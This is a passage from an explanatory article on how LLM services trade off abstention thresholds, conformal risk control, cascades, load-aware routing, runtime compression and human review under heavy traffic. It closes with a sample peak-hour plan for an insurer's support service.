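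Limiting the error rate among answers given is harder, because this rate can go up or down as the threshold falls. Suppose the limit is 10%. At a threshold of 90%, the system gives 50 answers and 3 are wrong (6%). At 80%, it gives 80 answers and 10 are wrong (12.5%). At 70%, it gives 120 answers and 11 are wrong (9.2%). The lowest of these thresholds that meets the limit is 70%, but the 40 answers added by lowering the threshold from 80% may have contained only one error by luck.

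*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which this kind of scan exceeds its limit. Its alternative method starts from a strict threshold shown to be safe on separate data, then lowers it by only a few steps. This method gives a valid guarantee, but it can be very cautious and sometimes can't certify any threshold.

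The guarantee holds only on average, so a threshold chosen from one particular set of graded questions can allow more errors than the limit. With 19 errors in 200 answers, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the true error rate at the chosen threshold could easily be 11% or 12%. The average can also hide a high error rate on one kind of question, as an overall calibration score can, so an operator who needs a limit for legal questions has to run the procedure on legal questions alone.

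### When traffic or configuration changes

The argument about shuffling 201 questions works only if the new question comes from the same source as the graded ones and the system handles it the same way. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability.

Changes in traffic break the guarantee. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering phishing and spam email, shows that if the calibration data and the new data differ by $\varepsilon$, the limit rises from $\alpha$ to at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sources. Suppose 5% of a service's traffic switches to a new product that the graded questions never mentioned. Then $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.05, and a 10% limit becomes 15% in the worst case. Monitoring can warn the operator that traffic has changed, but the guarantee returns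 only when the operator recalibrates or uses a method designed for changing data.

A new configuration can invalidate the guarantee even when the questions stay the same. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the probability of the most likely city from 60% to 78%. If the operator uses that probability as the score, the answer now clears a 75% threshold, although it is no more likely to be correct.

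Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect for a related method. Instead of answering or abstaining, their system returns a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They tested eight open models with up to 7 billion parameters in 12 combinations of numerical precision and temperature. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, they ran the models at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5:

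| Configuration used to set the threshold | Sets containing the right option |
|---|---|
| The same one | 90.2% |
| A different one, average | 63.9% |
| A different one, worst case | 50.8% |

The size of the effect varied widely. On a test of choosing phone actions, the average stayed within a few points of the target. On another test, some models barely changed and others failed badly, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which changes would do harm. Calibrating each configuration separately and using the most conservative threshold restored the target in nearly every case, but it made the sets larger. A system that abstains would likewise use the highest threshold, which lowers coverage. An operator who logs the configuration with each request can avoid that loss of coverage by giving each configuration its own threshold.

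### Partial answers

Under the rule so far, the system either gives its whole answer or declines. But a system can also leave out the doubtful parts, express doubt in words or ask the user a question. There is less evidence on these options, partly because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, most tests give them no credit.

To leave out doubtful claims, a system needs a score for each claim. Suppose an answer about a bridge gives its opening year with 97% confidence, its designer with 92% and its cost with 55%. With $L = 3$, the system should keep the year and the designer and drop the cost. Conformal methods can also set the threshold for claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes an algorithm that computes this threshold from scored and graded claims.

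However, a threshold for single claims doesn't make the whole answer equally reliable. If an answer contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Claims can also depend on one another. Removing a step from a calculation leaves its conclusion unsupported, and removing a caveat can make a true statement misleading. The system should tell users when it has left something out, or they may mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

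Hedging keeps the doubtful answer but warns the user. Suppose $L = 9$ for a plain answer. A hedged answer that turns out to be right earns only 0.5, because the user has to check it, and a wrong one costs only 1, because the check usually catches it. Hedging is better than abstaining when $0.5p - (1-p) > 0$, or above 67%. A plain answer is better than a hedged one when

$$p - 9(1-p) > 0.5p - (1-p)$$

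which means above about 94%. The system should therefore answer plainly above 94%, hedge between 67% and 94%, and abstain below that. The option to hedge raises the threshold for a plain answer, which was 90%.

For the 100 answers in the table above, hedging the 30 answers with a score of 80% adds $0.5 \times 24 - 6 = 6$ points, raising the total from 20 to 26 and coverage from 40% to 70%. But this depends on users taking the hedge seriously. If they ignore it, those 30 answers are worth $24 - 9 \times 6 = -30$, and the total falls to −10. An operator should find out whether users check hedged answers before relying on them. The hedge also needs to reflect the score, because a model that adds "probably" to every answer gives users no reason to check one more than another.

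A clarifying question helps when a model is unsure because the request is ambiguous. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The chatbots answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and all three were wrong. The letters could mean different things in different fields, so asking where the user had seen them would have been more useful than guessing.

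Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and the system would have a 95% chance of being right if it knew which one the user meant. If it guesses the meaning, its chance of being right is slightly less than 50%, so with a penalty of $L = 3$ for a wrong answer, it should abstain rather than guess, for a score of 0. If it asks the user instead, and the delay lowers the score by 0.1, its expected score is $0.95 - 3 \times 0.05 - 0.1 = 0.70$.

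Sampling several answers can help distinguish an ambiguous request from a fact the model lacks. If the samples reflect different interpretations of the request, the system should ask the user which meaning is right. If they share an interpretation but give conflicting facts, such as different dates, the system should search, hedge or abstain, because a clarifying question can't supply a fact that neither the model nor the user has.

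## Handling more requests than the system can serve well

A service that can answer 100 requests a minute will sometimes receive 120. If the operator lets requests wait, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour it holds 600 requests, and a new request waits six minutes. If traffic then falls to 60 a minute, the queue takes another 15 minutes to clear. Queueing works for short bursts, but in a long overload the wait grows until users give up.

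The operator has four other choices, and some of them are much easier for users to notice than others:

| Choice | What the user notices | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | A delay | Unchanged |
| Refuse some requests | A message to try later | Unchanged among the answers given |
| Make the model think less | Usually just a faster reply | Likely to rise on hard tasks |
| Use a smaller or compressed model | Usually just a faster reply | Likely to rise, by an amount that needs testing |
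| Hand over to people | A delay | Depends on how well people check |

Queues and refusals annoy people, but the answers that do go out are as reliable as before.

### Trying a cheap model first

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system passes the question to a stronger model if the cheap model's confidence score is too low. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) cites a cascade that cut use of the strongest model by up to 82.5%.

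The threshold for passing questions on also controls the load. Of the earlier 100 calibrated answers, 40 were scored at 95%, 30 at 80%, 20 at 60% and ten at 30%. Suppose the strong model costs ten times as much per question and correctly answers 90% of the questions it receives.

| Lowest score the system accepts from the cheap model | Questions passed on | Total cost | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
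| 95% | 60 | 700 | 8 |
| 80% | 30 | 400 | 11 |
| 60% | 10 | 200 | 17 |
| 30% | 0 | 100 | 23 |

At a busy moment, lowering the threshold from 80% to 60% halves the cost but adds six errors.

A cascade needs a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for scoring educational assessments. The Claude cascade matched the large model's scoring quality at 76% lower cost and 61% lower delay. The cascade that started with Gemini Lite lost accuracy because the small model almost always reported near-full confidence, so its scores didn't show which cases to pass on. Correcting the confidence scores first can also help. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), this raised the accuracy of a cascade of two Llama models, whatever share of questions the smaller one answered.

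Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, found that two-model cascades beat choosing a single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Longer cascades are less clearly worthwhile. In simulations, they improved accuracy on four of five benchmarks, but only when the confidence score was accurate and reflected only whether the current model was right. A score that measures general difficulty is less useful because it sends on questions that the stronger model will also get wrong.

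Models also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cascades of automated graders, in which a cheap grader keeps its confident verdicts and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Errors that both graders made were most common among the cheap grader's most confident verdicts, so passing those verdicts on would often have produced the same mistake at a higher cost.

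*Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the confidence threshold with a set of plausible answers. The system accepts an answer only if it is the only one in the set, and the operator chooses the share of errors to allow. Like the conformal methods for abstention, this requires graded questions that resemble the traffic, but traffic during a surge may be unusual.

### Routers that take the load into account

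A router picks a model based on the question, before any model has answered. Many routers ignore how busy each model is. In *RouteBalance*, Da and Kalyvianaki (2026) tested one that sent 55% of requests to the largest of four Qwen2.5 models, however long that model's queue was. As traffic increased from 12 to 42 requests a second, the average response time rose from 5.9 to 14.3 seconds.

Their own router, RouteBalance, collects requests for a fraction of a second and assigns them as a group. For each request, it finds the 50 most similar prompts in a graded collection and uses them to predict how good and how long each model's answer would be. It then checks how busy each copy of each model is and picks the copy with the best weighted score for quality, speed and cost. With its default weights, response times stayed between 4.6 and 4.9 seconds at all six traffic levels.

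The table compares RouteBalance with 41 settings of other methods at each traffic level, at equal quality:

| Requests per second | Median cut in response time | Median cut in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23% | 26% |
| 18 | 27% | 31% |
| 24 | 31% | 32% |
| 30 | 37% | 32% |
| 36 | 47% | 37% |
| 42 | 60% | 33% |

Part of the gain comes from using the largest model less when traffic is heavy. At the lowest traffic level, RouteBalance sent this model 65% of the requests it predicted the model would answer best. At the highest level, it sent 53%. A user who asks the same question twice may therefore get answers from different models, depending on traffic.

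Average quality barely fell, but the experiment didn't measure confident errors. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, compared each answer with a reference and scored it from 0 to 1. A hundred vague answers that each score 0.7 have the same average as 70 perfect answers and 30 false ones that score zero.

A router that takes load into account may choose the larger model, because a busy model with 3 billion parameters can be slower than an idle one with 14 billion (Kabir, Xue and colleagues, 2026, *HW-Router*). Their router checks queue lengths and memory use before it chooses, and it cut response times by a factor of 3.4 to 3.9 compared with two routers that ignore this information. They report no loss of quality, but again they measured quality only as an average score from a model acting as judge.

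How an operator divides hardware between models can also affect quality. *RouterWise* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) found that the best achievable quality varied by up to 87% between setups of the same GPUs with the same limit on delay. Rearranging the hardware may therefore avoid some downgrades. The router predicted these quality scores, so the 87% doesn't measure how many wrong answers a better setup would prevent.

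An operator would often rather state the accuracy they need than adjust weights. Bhatti, Vaddina and Birru (2026), in *PROTEUS*, trained a router that accepts an accuracy target with each request. When the target was fixed, average accuracy met every target on two sets of test questions, from 85% to 91% on the first set and from 85% to 95% on the second. When the target changed during a run, accuracy met it 77% of the time on the first set and 82% to 86% on the second. Some of the misses on the first set were probably unavoidable, because the targets went as high as 95% and perfect routing would have reached only 91.4%.

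Accuracy is closer than a judge's score to what an operator needs, but a 90% target still allows ten wrong answers in every hundred, and the results don't show how many of those were confident errors. The router also needs graded answers for training. The models in the test date from early 2025 or earlier.

### Compressing a model only during bursts

A permanently compressed model gives up some quality even when there is capacity to spare. *Efficient and Workload-Aware LLM Serving via Runtime Layer Swapping* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes MorphServe, a system that compresses parts of a model only when traffic is heavy. MorphServe ranks the model's layers in advance by how much compressing each one changes the output. When load passes a threshold, such as a wait of more than 100 milliseconds or 85% use of the memory that holds requests in progress, it replaces the least sensitive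 layers with low-precision copies.

During a burst of requests, MorphServe swaps model layers for 4-bit versions, which frees memory so that more requests can run at once. It restores the original layers when the burst ends. Swapping in a 4-bit layer takes about 6 milliseconds on a model with 7 billion parameters.

In tests on four models from 2023 and 2024, MorphServe's more conservative mode delivered the first token 2.2 to 3.9 times sooner than the uncompressed model for the slowest 5% of requests. Quality scores fell by 0.1% to 2.2%, compared with 2.3% to 9.5% for a model that stayed compressed.

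These scores, F1 and Rouge-L, measure how much the output overlaps with a reference text. A summary with one wrong figure in otherwise correct sentences loses very little on either, so the test could easily miss an increase in confident errors. The test also didn't measure confidence.

MorphServe can also swap layers partway through a reply, so a single reply may come from two configurations of the model. Operators who use it should log how many layers were compressed during each reply and for how much of it, and check the answering threshold on replies that include a swap.

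### When a weaker model adds to the load

Users who get a bad answer often ask again. Sanabria (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, works out what this does to an overloaded service. If an answer fails the user with probability $d$, and a dissatisfied user tries again with probability $\rho$, the average number of attempts per task is

$$M = 1 + d\rho + (d\rho)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-d\rho}$$

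Suppose 80% of users try again after a failed attempt. A strong model that succeeds 90% of the time then averages $1/(1 - 0.1 \times 0.8) = 1.09$ attempts per task, while a weaker one that succeeds 60% of the time averages 1.47. If each attempt with the weaker model takes 80% as much capacity as one with the strong model, the weaker model uses $0.8 \times 1.47 = 1.18$ times the capacity of one strong-model attempt per task, about 8% more than the strong model uses per task. The weaker model would save capacity only if each of its attempts took less than 74% as much as a strong-model attempt.

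Sanabria gives an example in which switching to a weaker model makes a surge worse. The strong model completes 30,000 requests a second, but 33,300 arrive, so the queue grows by 3,300 a second. The operator then switches everyone to a weaker model that completes 50,000 a second. That model fails on 60% of requests and 80% of the affected users retry, which adds 24,000 requests a second, so the queue now grows by 7,300 a second. The weaker model uses 42% less energy per task, so an operator who watched only the electricity bill would think the switch had worked.

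The service can also stay on the weaker model after the surge ends. In the same example, normal traffic keeps about 2,000 requests in progress on the strong model, but about 2,300 on the weaker one because of retries. If the rule is to switch back when the number falls below 2,200, the service never switches back. It is safer to base the decision on an estimate of whether the strong model could handle the current traffic, excluding retries.

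Downgrading only some requests can avoid the problem. Suppose 30% of the traffic is simple jobs that the weaker model fails only 5% of the time, and 30% of those failures lead to a retry. Moving just these jobs to the weaker model before the surge keeps the service within capacity. Sanabria's general rule is to start by downgrading the users who are harmed least per unit of capacity freed.

Sanabria simulated services based on five AI companies' models. A rule that downgraded everyone once the backlog passed a trigger kept delays within the limit only for the service based on Kimi, where no policy did better than always using the strong model. The simulations use assumed retry rates and have users retry instantly, so operators should measure their own rates before relying on the results. The paper also assumes that congested providers degrade their service, although Anthropic said in 2025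 that it never reduces quality because of demand.

Errors that nobody notices cause no retries. Suppose users notice only half of the wrong answers in the first example, and 80% of those who notice try again:

| | Strong model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| Capacity used per task | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| Tasks that end with a right answer | 94% | 71% |
| Tasks that end with an unnoticed error | 5% | 24% |

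The weaker model now saves about 9% of capacity, but nearly a quarter of its tasks end with a wrong answer that the user believes. A falling retry rate can therefore mean either that answers have improved or that their errors have become harder to spot. The operator has to grade answers to find out which has happened.

### What handing over to people costs

The basic threshold rule gave declining a value of zero. If every question needs an answer, declining means passing it to a person, and that becomes expensive when staff are busy. Let $c$ be the net cost of handing over, including staff time and the user's wait, on the scale where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs $L$. The system should answer when $p - L(1-p) > -c$, which means

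$$p > \frac{L-c}{1+L}$$

With $L = 9$ and a cost of 0.5, the threshold is 85%. If a long queue for staff raises the cost to 4, the threshold falls to 50%. In the cascade example, the system would then give 90 of the 100 answers instead of 40, and users would see 16 errors instead of 2, even though the model hasn't changed.

That may be the best available choice if the user needs an answer immediately, but often the user can wait. If asking the user to come back tomorrow carries a loss of only 1, the system should do that instead of handing the request to a person at a loss of 4, and the threshold stays at 80%.

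When staff can't take every doubtful question, they should start with those where they can prevent the most harm. Handing a question over instead of answering it gains $L(1-p) - p - c$. For a question about a drug dose with $L = 99$ and a score of 95%, the gain is 4 minus the cost of handing over. For a billing question with $L = 1$ and a score of 60%, the gain is negative even if staff time is free. The dose question should therefore go to a person first, even though its score is much higher.

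### Whether people catch the errors

Handing an answer to a person helps only if that person checks it. A reviewer with three minutes for each case can open the source. A reviewer with 30 seconds may only read the draft, where a confident error can look correct. In the example above, the 60 answers below the 85% threshold include 21 wrong ones. If reviewers catch 80% of these at a normal pace and 50% when rushed (both invented figures), the number of errors they miss rises from about 4 to about 10. The value of $c$ should include the harm from those missed errors.

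An operator can measure how often reviewers actually catch errors by adding answers known to be wrong to the review queue. Half should sound assured and half should contain hedges, and reviewers should see both kinds at their normal and peak paces. The test should also include correct answers, to show whether reviewers are checking the answers or just rejecting any that contain a hedge. If reviewers catch fewer errors when the wording is assured, they could look at the source before seeing the model's draft.

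In 2025, West Midlands Police in England prepared intelligence material for a football match in Birmingham on 6 November between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The material cited an invented earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham. Several people at the force failed to catch the error, and it helped to justify a ban on Maccabi's supporters.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, repeatedly denied to MPs that the force had used AI. Weeks later he admitted that the error came from Microsoft's Copilot, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, quotes his letter to MPs, in which he said senior officers had believed the match came from a Google search. Harris (2026), in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, reports that a committee of MPs then found more inaccurate evidence from Copilot in the case.

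In August 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog, described an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. It is also investigating whether senior officers checked the briefing properly, and has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. The public accounts don't show whether Copilot's wording or a lack of time contributed. But the senior officers were wrong about where the claim came from, and if each claim had come with its source, they would have had a reason to check this one.

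Courts have the same problem on a larger scale. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) is a public list of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced invented material, typically fake citations. Vaquill, a legal software company, counted 2,184 cases on the list on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The list covers only court decisions, so it leaves out filings in which nobody noticed the fake. Subtler errors are probably even more likely to get through, because anyone can check a citation by looking up the case.

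### A written plan for peak hours

A written plan lets the operator make these decisions before the queue starts to grow. The following example is for an insurance company's support service. The numbers are invented, and each company would need to set its own.

| Level | Trigger, lasting two minutes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected wait above 10 seconds | Pause work that nobody is waiting for, such as overnight summaries, and show users the expected wait |
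| 2 | Above 30 seconds | Lower the effort for types of question that lost no accuracy at low effort in tests |
| 3 | Above 60 seconds | Use a smaller model for simple requests, such as opening hours and address formats |
| 4 | Above three minutes | Refuse new simple requests, give a time to return, and offer a call back for the rest |

If the company can predict a surge, such as one on the morning after a storm, it starts level 2 before the surge arrives. It steps down one level when new requests, not counting retries, have stayed within the lower level's capacity for ten minutes.

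The system always uses the full configuration for decisions on claims, questions about medical cover or legal deadlines, agent tasks that move money or delete records, and tasks already in progress. When capacity runs out, these requests wait or go to a person.

Before using any downgrade, staff run the same graded questions at every service level under realistic traffic and count wrong answers separately from refusals. They plan a downgrade only for question types where errors stay within the company's limit. Each level has its own calibration correction and confidence threshold for answering, and the system logs which level produced each answer.

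**Human review.** Each reviewer takes at most 20 cases an hour, however long the queue is. Customers whose cases exceed that limit get a call back. For questions with $L = 9$, the threshold never falls below 80%, because the company would rather ask a customer to wait than give an answer that is less likely to be right.

**Notice to users.** Each answer from level 2 or 3 includes its own notice, which is more likely than a page banner to stay with the text when someone copies it. The notice reads: "We are busy, so this answer comes from a faster mode that may make more mistakes. You can wait about four minutes for a full answer." Business customers who use the API get the model's name and effort setting with every reply, so their software can reject a downgraded answer.
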